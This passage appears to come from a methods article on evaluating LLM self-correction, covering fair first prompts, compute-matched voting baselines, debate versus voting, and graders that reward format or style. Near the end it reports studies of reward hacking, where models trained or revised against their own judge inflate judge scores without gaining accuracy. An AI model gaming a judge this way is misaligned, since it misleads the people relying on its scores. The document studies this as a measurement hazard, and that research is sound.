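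Better prompts do not explain all of the gain from training on correct answers. About 15 points of it remain in the table, and this training also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a set of contest problems written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues added that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

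*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) provides a more direct test. It compared trained and untrained models using the same prompts and sampling settings, and also tested the untrained models with the first two tokens (words or fragments of text) of every response fixed in advance. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting each response with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. A similar opening raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about level with its trained counterpart, but made little difference to its programming score.

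Wang and colleagues chose these openings without using any correct answers. They collected 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce, used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. Reinforcement learning also made the chosen openings more likely, which helps explain why starting responses with them recovers so much of the gain. Longer responses don't account for the improvement, since Olmo-3-7B also did better when both sets of responses had the same length limit.

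"Okay" is not really an instruction, and no one would have thought to include it in a fair first prompt. Chandak and colleagues had standard prompts and recommended settings in mind. Training also means that users don't have to find the right opening. But the result shows that a low starting score may be a poor measure of what a model can do. Wang and colleagues created a new cue by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo's training data, after which responses that began with "Chicken" scored 37.2% instead of 2.4%.

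### Running the check

Anyone with access to the model and the prompts can test whether a gain depends on a weak start.

1. List everything that the correction step contains: instructions, examples, documents, tools and any extra training.
2. Move each item to the first step, unless it cannot exist until there is a draft. A list of required words can move. An error message from running the draft cannot.
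3. Tune both steps equally, with the same number of attempts, on questions that play no part in the final test.
4. Run the first step with the old prompt and the new one, and apply the correction step to both sets of answers.
5. Compare the starting score with published scores for the same model.

The fourth step separates the effect of a better first prompt from the effect of correction, which a single before-and-after comparison combines. In the constrained-writing re-run, the better first prompt raised the score by 28.8 points (from 53.0 to 81.8), and correction after that prompt lowered it by 6.7 points. An experimenter who changes one item at a time can also learn which item mattered, which the re-run cannot show.

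The first prompt and the correction prompt need equal tuning. A critic who improves only the first may find a loss that a little work on the second would have avoided. Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts with Llama-2 on school mathematics, where its first answers were 62.0% correct. After one round of revision, accuracy was 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo, the best prompt led to only one fewer correct answer out of 200. None of the three produced a gain for either model, but anyone who had tried only the worst would have greatly overstated the harm.

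A prompt that works best for one model may also work badly for another. The opening about Python that helped the Qwen2.5-Math models lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%. A first prompt copied from another paper, even a good paper, may therefore not be fair to the model being tested.

Published scores can alert experimenters that their own starting score is too low. But *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the full Spurious Rewards paper, warns that sensitivity to prompts makes scores from different papers less comparable. The model version, the test questions, the number of worked examples and the length limit all need to match. MATH-500 is a subset of the larger MATH benchmark, so a score on one can't be used to check a score on the other. If everything matches and the starting score is still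 ten points below the published one, the experimenters should find out why before they credit their method with making up the difference. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the output for every question, so that others can look for the cause.

### When a weak start is acceptable

A weak first answer does not matter if a claim concerns only the final output, but the comparison must still include the obvious alternative, a single prompt with the full instructions. In constrained writing, that prompt would have outperformed self-correction.

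Requirements can also emerge after the first answer, as when a client reads a draft and then decides it should be shorter or suitable for children. An experiment on such requests should leave the new requirement out of the first prompt, then compare the revision with a fresh attempt that has the complete instructions. If the fresh attempt is as good as the revision, the model can handle the new requirement but gains nothing from having the draft.

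A developer may also want correction to make up for vague prompts from users. An experiment on this should use prompts from real users, because prompts that researchers have deliberately made vague may be worse than any the system will receive. It should also test adding the missing requirement automatically to every user's prompt before the model answers, which takes less compute than correction.

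## Comparing at equal cost

Even when the first prompt is as good as the correction prompt, a self-correction loop has an advantage over a single answer because the model writes more text. A compute-matched baseline removes this advantage by giving a simpler method the same amount of compute as the loop. The usual choice is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent answers.

### Why repeated attempts raise accuracy

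Suppose a model takes a test of two-option questions, picking the right option 80% of the time on three quarters of them and 30% of the time on the rest. A single attempt is right on 67.5% of questions. A majority vote over three independent attempts is right on 72.6%, over five on 74.7%, and over nine on 76.0%. Accuracy rises without the model finding any mistakes. With many votes, the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy eventually falls back to 75%.

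*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind to explain why self-consistency improves smoothly with budget and then levels off. With more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. If a language model gets an arithmetic problem right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer will still usually win.

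### Tracing the baseline

Voting works with any number of attempts, so it produces a curve of accuracy against cost. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, describes a cheap way to trace it:

1. Sample 16 independent solutions to each question and record the length of each.
2. Draw some of the 16 at random, take the most common answer and add up the lengths. Repeat this 200 times for each of eight group sizes from 1 to 16, and average the results.
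3. Run the method under test on the same questions and count every token it generates, including criticisms and discarded drafts.
4. Read the voting curve at that cost, using a straight line between the two nearest points.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, voting accuracy rises from 70.1% with one sampled attempt, at 297 tokens per question, to 80.9% at 4,749 tokens. Self-Refine scored 72.0% using 1,784 tokens, which is 1.9 points above one attempt but 6.3 points below the 78.3% estimated for voting at the same token count. That estimate comes from linear interpolation, which slightly understates voting accuracy because the curve flattens as it rises, so any interpolation error favours Self-Refine.

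Other researchers set the same spending cap for each method. This is easier, but methods may use very different shares of the cap. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each of two methods four times the budget of a single answer. On mathematics problems with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sampling three answers and choosing one cost $0.176 per problem, while criticising and revising one answer cost $0.096.

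### What to count

| Unit of cost | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model | Ignores length, so a brief criticism costs as much as a full solution |
| Generated tokens | Makes reading free, which favours debate and other methods with long prompts |
| Input and generated tokens | Favours voting, which sends only the question |
| Delay | Favours voting, because attempts can run at the same time and revisions cannot |
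| Money | Depends on prices, and allows comparison with a different model |

Choosing whether to match calls or generated tokens can change the baseline considerably. On GSM8K, Self-Refine with a 3-billion-parameter model made seven calls but generated only 1,436 tokens, because its criticisms were short. Seven independent attempts would have generated about 2,100. Matching calls would therefore have compared Self-Refine with a vote over seven attempts, whereas matching generated tokens compares it with a vote over fewer than five.

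Models use the most input tokens when they read each other's work. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a small model, in which each copy read the other nine's reasoning before revising. These debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy revise alone, for equal or lower accuracy. Best-of-N also uses many input tokens when the model itself does the choosing, because it has to reread all the candidates. Mirzaei reconstructed the prompts and found that best-of-N used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every generated token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both input and generated tokens widened best-of-N's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

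Providers usually price input and output tokens separately, and some charge only once for a prompt that produces several samples, which makes voting cheaper. Comparing prices also raises the question of whether to pay for a better model instead. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems when it wrote three answers and chose one, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer per problem, at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the standard price, its three-answer method cost $0.088 per problem and was reasonable value.

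Mirzaei counts generated tokens because that measure favors revision and debate most. If they still perform worse than voting, counting input tokens or latency as well would widen the gap.

### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues applied an early version of this control to debate, a form of correction in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. The paper that introduced the method they tested had compared three debating copies with a vote over three samples, but three copies that answer once and revise twice produce nine responses. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, whereas the original had used 100 questions.

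| Responses per question | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, and debate improved on that by more than six points. Debate also scored slightly higher than voting over three responses. But when both methods used nine responses, debate scored 5.2 points lower than voting, and its second round of revision had not raised its score.

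In 2024, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to seven methods and several models, with at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting matched or beat debate and Reflexion on all five of their main benchmarks. They also found that answers became less varied with each round of debate, as copies moved towards one another's answers, whereas independent samples stayed varied. A vote can only cancel errors that differ, so having several copies no longer helps if debate leads them all to the same wrong answer.

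They found one clear exception, Tree of Thoughts. In this method, a model explores partial solutions and drops those it judges unpromising. It beat voting by a wide margin when GPT-4 played Game of 24, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than voting on the same puzzle. Checking a solution to this puzzle is easier than finding one, but apparently only the stronger model could take advantage of that.

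### Seven methods against repeated sampling

The 2024 study used 100 questions per dataset and gave no error bars, so chance could have produced many of its differences. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. No method had access to the correct answers. The seven methods were:

- a single chain of thought
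- Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan before the solution
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and revision
- Reflexion, which reflects and retries if the model judges its own answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-N, in which the model chooses among eight samples
- debate, in which three copies revise twice and then vote

The largest model ran only four of these, making 36 comparisons in all. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of voting at the same number of generated tokens, in percentage points. Bold marks results reliably worse than voting after a correction for testing several methods at once.

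| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH-500 | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH-500 | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1** |
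| Best-of-N | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1** | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method was reliably better than voting in any setting, and ten results were reliably worse. Only two of those ten are still reliably worse under a stricter correction that covers all 36 comparisons.

Some of the 36 comparisons could show little because the method used about as many tokens as one sample, so it had no extra tokens to justify. This was true of chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve, and Reflexion on the smallest model. The first row mainly shows the effect of sampling temperature, which was zero for the single chain and 0.7 for voting. In each of the other 24 comparisons, the method used more than twice the tokens of a single attempt and scored below voting. These results are far from independent because they share questions and baseline samples, but the direction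 was the same for every model and benchmark.

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought while using five or six times as many tokens. Revision did no net harm in those settings, but Self-Refine fell behind because using the same tokens for more attempts would have raised accuracy.

Comparing debate with a single attempt can mislead. On GSM8K, the 3B model scored 86.7% with debate and 83.3% with a single chain of thought, a gain of five questions out of 150. But debate generated 2,681 tokens per question, against 295 for the single chain. About nine independent attempts would use as many tokens as debate, and a vote over them scores 89.0%. Debate is 2.3 points lower, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below voting to 1.7 above. This does not establish that debate is worse than voting, and a small advantage remains possible, but extra attempts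 alone could account for debate's whole gain over a single answer.

The "never reliably better" finding holds only for the full set of questions. Mirzaei limited each call to 1,024 tokens and marked an answer wrong if the model reached the limit before stating it. Single-attempt methods lost 10% or more of their MATH-500 answers this way, while best-of-N and debate lost well under 1%. Mirzaei then reran the analysis on only the questions that every method had answered. For the 7B model on MATH-500, this left 109 of 150 questions, and best-of-N went from 2.4 points below voting to a reliable 2.7 points above. Those questions were shorter and easier than the rest, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

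### The same samples, chosen or counted

Different methods produce different answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of judging. Best-of-N allows a stricter test. Mirzaei took the eight samples from which the model had chosen and counted the votes among them. Both methods used the same model and samples, and generated the same number of tokens except for the few in which the model stated its choice.

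| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Votes counted | Difference | Choice differs from vote, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 30 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 55 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 17 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 48 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 8 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 24 |

Counting was reliably better with the two smaller models. With the 7B model, both intervals include zero. Mirzaei describes the gap as shrinking steadily with model size, though on MATH-500 it grew from the 1.5B to the 3B model before it closed.

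The gap closed mostly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7B model was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than 50% of these cases to beat the vote. These percentages come from a handful of questions, but researchers can measure the same rate in larger models.

The test also put the judge at a disadvantage, because the prompt told the model to reply with only the number of the best solution, which left no room to reason about the choice. The smallest model picked the first candidate about three quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model read three of its own solutions to each competition problem and chose one. Across 292 sets of solutions, choosing gave 186 right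 answers and voting gave 182, a difference well within chance. Leaving out the judge reduced the cost by 12–21%. Newer models no longer seem to do worse by judging their own answers than by voting, but judging has not yet improved accuracy enough to justify its added cost.

### Methods that do not run

Reflexion's scores on the smallest model were positive because the method never got past the first attempt. Reflexion has the model check each answer, and reflects and retries only if the model labels the answer incorrect. The 1.5B model labeled its answers to all 300 questions correct, although 26% of its GSM8K answers and 54% of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. A single attempt uses little compute, so the equal-compute baseline was low too, and Reflexion looked like one of the better methods.

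With the 3B model, the same code retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Wording the yes-or-no question differently might also have changed how often the smaller model answered no. Mirzaei built the forced version to test reflection separately from the decision to reflect, and it scored below voting in all six settings. Only the unforced version tests Reflexion as originally described.

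A failure in running a method can also make it look worse than it is. When Yang and colleagues' models wrote three programs and chose one, accuracy was 8.6 points lower on average than with a single answer. But in many cases the judging step returned no choice, so the experiment submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost. On tasks that involved operating apps, one model, MiniMax M2.5, failed to complete the planning stages in 159 of 160 runs, so its success rate of nearly zero doesn't show whether comparing plans helps.

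Mirzaei's own analysis had two faults of this kind. It first scored best-of-N by majority vote and discarded the model's choice, which made best-of-N appear to match the baseline. Also, 151 requests failed because eight long solutions did not fit into one prompt. The remaining questions were much easier than the full set. With a chain of thought, the 1.5B model scored 67.9% on them, compared with 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei fixed both faults before publication. Final accuracy would not have revealed either one, so experimenters need to log how often each step ran, what it returned and which questions are missing.

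### When reading takes room from reasoning

Debate takes a lot of compute, but measuring that compute doesn't explain why the gains so rarely justify it. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) offer an explanation in *Think More or Read More?* for cases where reading and reasoning share a limited number of tokens, which they call the window: each message an agent reads leaves fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Suppose that each agent has a window of 2,000 tokens, that the question and instructions take 200, and that each message from another agent takes 200. In a group of six, an agent that reads the other five messages has 800 tokens left for reasoning, while an agent that reads none has 1,800.

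An agent's accuracy rises with the room it has to reason, slowly at first, then steeply around the length of a typical solution, until it reaches a ceiling. Reading can pay only by raising that ceiling. With the same number of agents and votes, debate can beat voting only if:

**rise in ceiling × share of ceiling reached after reading > original ceiling × share of ceiling lost by reading**

Suppose an agent's accuracy has a ceiling of 80%. Without messages, the agent has room to reach 95% of that ceiling, or 76% accuracy. After reading them, it has room to reach only 80% of the ceiling, or 64% accuracy. The messages would therefore have to raise the ceiling above 95% to improve accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues measured how messages affected the ceiling for four model-task pairs and found that the ceiling moved only slightly, up in some cases and down in others.

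They then compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four reasoning benchmarks, and various windows and group sizes. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. In a paired test, voting was reliably better in 57%, debate was reliably better in 0.5%, and there was no clear difference in the rest.

These totals depend heavily on which windows the researchers included. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, largely because debating agents had almost no room to answer. The lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens, and with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K it was indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000. Many current systems have far larger windows, so the 93% is weak evidence about them. The results at large windows are more relevant, and there debate did about as well as voting but still required an extra round.

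Choi, Zhu and Li used a mathematical model to reach a compatible result in *Debate or Vote* (2025). In the model, an agent's belief in the right answer changes during debate, but its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Discussion therefore makes some agents right and others wrong without helping on average, and the gain comes from voting. This result depends on an assumption about how agents update their beliefs, which they relax in an extension.

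The token-budget theory also applies to an agent that revises alone. The agent has to use part of its token budget to reread its own draft, and it gets no benefit from voting.

### Larger models

Most of these results come from small models and mathematics. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite for larger models. Sharma and Chopra ran five open models, including Qwen3-235B, for three, six or nine steps of up to 4,096 tokens each. The steps were either independent attempts or successive refinements that continued from the model's earlier reasoning. Refinement scored higher in 43 of 45 settings. With six steps on the AIME 2025 contest problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% by refinement and 30.0% by voting among the independent attempts.

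The 4,096-token limit on each step probably explains much of that gap. Hard contest problems can take more tokens than that to solve. A refinement step can continue from where the last one stopped, but an independent attempt that is cut off has no answer. The experiment may have compared one long solution with six unfinished ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, refinement led by less than five points in ten settings and trailed slightly in one. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems, and some of the figures conflict. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 with six steps, the main comparison gives refinement 60.0%, but a breakdown by seven voting rules gives at most 50.0%. A fairer test would let every attempt finish and then match the total tokens.

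If one long solution helps, it should also serve as a baseline. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate, at the same budget of reasoning tokens. They used questions that require combining several facts and models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

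Debate scored higher in some settings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark and a budget of 5,000 tokens, it reached 47.0%, against 41.9% for the single agent. But the budget was only a requested limit. A single Gemini call tended to stop well short of it, while debate's several calls produced more reasoning in total. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at greater length raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

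Yang and colleagues tested revision on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Over 120 attempts at mathematics problems, revision corrected one wrong answer, supplied one missing answer and spoiled one right answer. These models damaged far fewer answers than models from 2023, but they also corrected almost none. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, revision raised the number of correct answers from 46 to 48 out of 60 and nearly doubled the cost.

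*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports little evidence that existing revision methods solve problems that independent sampling cannot, because the model keeps returning to similar answers. When a different model was added to the loop, revision reached 3.3 percentage points more correct answers than independent sampling. That gain comes from mixing models, so a fair baseline would also have to sample from both.

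### Agents and tasks without a vote

An agent's actions change its surroundings, so it can't always make several attempts and vote. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that letting an agent work for longer improves its performance until it plateaus, after which it can fall. When an agent makes several attempts in parallel, at least one often succeeds, but the agent has trouble recognising which. In Yang and colleagues' app tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 without review. Having it review its own progress every two steps lowered this to 55 and raised the cost from $0.020 to $0.030 per task. When it drafted two plans and carried out one, it completed 82 tasks at about $0.020 each, though that small gain could be chance.

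Cooperation has a much better record when a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27B model on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could call the scorer. The researchers compared the best result from 100 independent agents with the best from ten teams of ten that shared notes on a forum. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average.

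The proposed explanation is that the best of several results depends on both their average and their spread. Ten teams produce fewer results to choose from than 100 agents working alone, but each extra result helps less than the one before. On one machine-learning task, a team's average had to be about 1.4 standard deviations above a single agent's to make up for having fewer results, and it was 2.3 standard deviations above. Sharing discoveries can raise the average because agents can see from the scores which ones work, a signal that agents in an ordinary debate lack.

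On the same task, extending one agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours also used 12 agent-hours, and they gained 5.4 points.

Essays and summaries have no scorer and no answers that a program can count. Mirzaei accepts that criticism may work better on them, since Self-Refine was largely designed for open-ended writing and a draft can improve in many small ways. The experiment still needs to control for the tokens spent on criticism and revision. An experimenter can spend the same number of tokens on several independent drafts and have the model choose one, or on a single draft with more planning. Judges can then compare the result with the revised draft without knowing which is which.

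## Checking that the grader counts only better answers

A revised answer can score higher than the first without being more correct. On most reasoning benchmarks, a program searches the model's text for a final answer and compares it with the key. If the program finds no answer, perhaps because the model reached its length limit, it marks the question wrong. If the model had already worked out the right answer but states it only on the second attempt, the score rises although the model has corrected nothing. When the grader is another model, it may prefer the revised text for its style, or make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

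### Content and format

Chen and colleagues separate changes in the answers from changes in whether the program can read them:

**total change = content change + format recovered − format lost**

Content change is the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, counting only questions where the program can read both answers. Format recovered is the share of questions with an unreadable first answer and a readable, correct revised one. Format lost is the share with a correct first answer and an unreadable revised one. If the program can read neither answer, the question scores zero both times, so it doesn't affect the measured gain.

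Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right at first, and revision has these effects:

| Effect of revision | Questions | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable wrong answer becomes right | 15 | +1.5 points |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 20 | −2.0 points |
| Unreadable answer becomes readable and right | 45 | +4.5 points |
| Right answer becomes unreadable | 5 | −0.5 points |

The number of answers marked right rose from 700 to 735, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. But among questions where the program could read both answers, revision spoiled five more answers than it fixed, so changes in content lowered the score by 0.5 points. The 20% repair rate (60 of the 300 first answers marked wrong) is also misleading, because the program had been unable to read 45 of those 60 first answers.

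The identity is exact, but we can't tell from it whether those 45 answers were right from the start. The model may have changed the answers as well as their formatting, so an experimenter has to check the first responses.

### How much of a gain is format

Chen and colleagues applied the identity to four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and to Google's Gemma-4-12B. They tested 29 main combinations of model, task and revision prompt, covering mathematics, code, multiple-choice exams and trivia. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for the 9B model on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, of which 13.8 points came from recovered format and 0.7 from content. Gemma gained between 0.5 and 4.0 points on three tasks without changing any readable answers. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format contributed a median of 5.5 points more than content.

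On TriviaQA, better answers accounted for 3.0 points of the 4B model's 3.3-point gain. For the two smallest models, changes to the content of answers lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points in five of six tests. The 2B model's MMLU result resembled the worked example, with its score rising by 8.0 points even though content changes lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

The direction of the effect could depend on the prompt. In their first experiments, Chen and colleagues asked for the answer after a marker and showed a placeholder in brackets, which models sometimes copied out instead of replacing. Their revision prompt also invited a full new solution, which often reached the length limit before the answer. They then replaced the placeholder with an example, asked for a brief review and allowed more tokens. Across eight combinations that they ran both ways, the total effect changed sign in these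 four:

| Model and task | Old prompts, total | Old prompts, content | New prompts, total | New prompts, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.4 | +8.0 | −2.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −4.7 |

In the first three rows, format accounts for the entire change. The old prompts made revised answers unreadable, so revision looked harmful. With the new prompts, most of the remaining format failures were in the first answers, so revision looked helpful. Format does not explain the last row, a set of school science questions, where the content figure also changed by nine points. However, the old content figures for multiple-choice tasks are unreliable because the program would accept any stray letter in the text as an answer.

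A test with the 4B model on MMLU varied only the wording of the revision prompt. Two prompts for a brief check raised the score by 10.5 and 11.0 points, while a prompt to work through the problem again lowered it by 1.0. Content accuracy didn't change by more than half a point with any of the prompts.

### Reading the same text again

To test whether unreadable responses already contained the right answer, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both responses and added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):". They then restricted the model's next output to valid option letters or, for arithmetic, to digits and number punctuation, which made every answer readable. If format had produced the gain, the total change should now move towards the content change.

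For the 9B model on MMLU, forced re-reading cut the total from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The content change, by the measure used in this test, was 0.8 points, so the gap between the two shrank by 67%, from 13.7 to 4.5 points. The median reduction was 71% across the combinations in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Chen and colleagues count eight such combinations, but only six of the results they list meet the 8% rule, with reductions of 55% to 85%. In the two where the gap closed completely, fewer than 8% of first answers were unreadable.

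The remaining gap of about five points on MMLU, for both the 4B and 9B models, has two possible explanations. Revision may have corrected some of the unreadable answers, or the added phrase may have led the model to choose an answer it had not yet reached. Forced re-reading requires new output from the model, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

A test that used less computation than revision added "Therefore, my final answer is" to unreadable first responses and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. On GSM8K, the 4B model then gave the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% after two rounds of revision. On two other tasks, revision recovered more answers than the continuation did, so it may have done more than fix the format on those tasks.

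Chen and colleagues also ran two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, through a free online service, which withdrew Hy3 partway through. Revision appeared to add 8.0 to 27.5 points in five combinations, but the net content change was zero in all five. However, 22% to 49% of first answers were unreadable, and the content figure covers only the 51% to 74% of questions with two readable answers. These runs also had no forced re-reading, so some of the recovered answers could be real corrections. They are therefore weak evidence about whether large models can correct themselves, but good evidence that using a large model does not make the grading program reliable.

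The main study has limits. Chen and colleagues discovered the format problem in an initial set of 16 combinations and only then added a rule excluding any combination with 25% or more unreadable answers in either round, which removed two of 31. They also repaired the program that read the continuations after seeing it miss answers, and they never registered their plan publicly. Revision also partly determines which questions have two readable answers, so the content figure describes a selected group of questions.

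Their rerun of an older method shows how easily such errors arise. The method asks a model to revise its answer only if it is not confident, and to put the answer between two pairs of hash signs. With this method, an older version of GPT-3.5 reportedly improved from 74.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K. In the rerun, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, even though the content of its answers improved by 0.5 points. Qwen also uses double hash signs for headings, which interfered with the program that looks for the answer. The rerun doesn't refute the original result, which nobody can repeat because OpenAI has retired that version of GPT-3.5.

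### Model judges that favour the revision

A grader can make many mistakes and still measure a change correctly, as long as its mistakes affect first and revised answers equally. On competition mathematics, Chen and colleagues replaced a program that compared answers as text with one that recognised equivalent expressions. The switch changed the grades of about 28% of readable answers from wrong to right, but the content change stayed the same because the stricter program had wrongly rejected first and revised answers equally often.

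Model judges can also be consistently strict or lenient. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote research papers and reviewed their own and each other's. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average, a larger effect than any preference for their own work. Every agent received its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, which did not rank its own papers first. A reviewer's leniency cancels out if it scores both the original and revised drafts, but switching to a more lenient reviewer for the revision can make it look better than the original when it isn't.

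The harder problem is a judge that rewards something revision adds. Earlier work found that model judges rate longer answers higher, and revised drafts are often longer. New wording can also look like improvement. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly edited its own instructions. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, but its behaviour did not measurably change.

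This makes it hard to interpret the large gains in *Self-Refine* on tasks where judges chose between drafts. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) attributes the smaller gains on reasoning tasks to models' difficulty in finding their own errors. That is plausible, but judges who liked the style of revised text would produce the same pattern.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text. High marks alone don't prove it, because a good model may deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement from the score a model gives its own response.

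Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program can check. Twelve models each judged outputs from all twelve. For each judge, the researchers divided the share of its own failed outputs that it wrongly passed by the share it wrongly passed among failed outputs from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, the ratio was reliably above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

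GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the errors behind its ratio were rare. Strong models also tend to fail in ways harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were reliably above 1.

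These comparisons are between different models' texts, but when one model writes both drafts and also judges them, a general preference for its own text favours both. Self-preference matters more when the first draft comes from a person or another model, because revision then replaces unfamiliar text with the judge's own. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), for example, models edited human-written essays over several rounds using a model judge's feedback, and people scored the essays separately. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) summarises that study's finding as inflated judge scores when one model both writes and judges. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, warns that repeated rounds can amplify this kind of bias.

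### Errors that the judge shares

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it is prone to the same faulty reasoning that produced the answer. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and the same model judged the answers without a key. Zhou then trained the model by rewarding answers that the judge accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, which a program checked against a hidden key, stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not become inflated.

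Zhou was training a model rather than having it revise its answers, and deliberately kept its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so it can be inflated much more when the model is weak. With normal reasoning and 84% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points. But selection alone can produce a large gap. When the judge chose among 16 programs written by a small model, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

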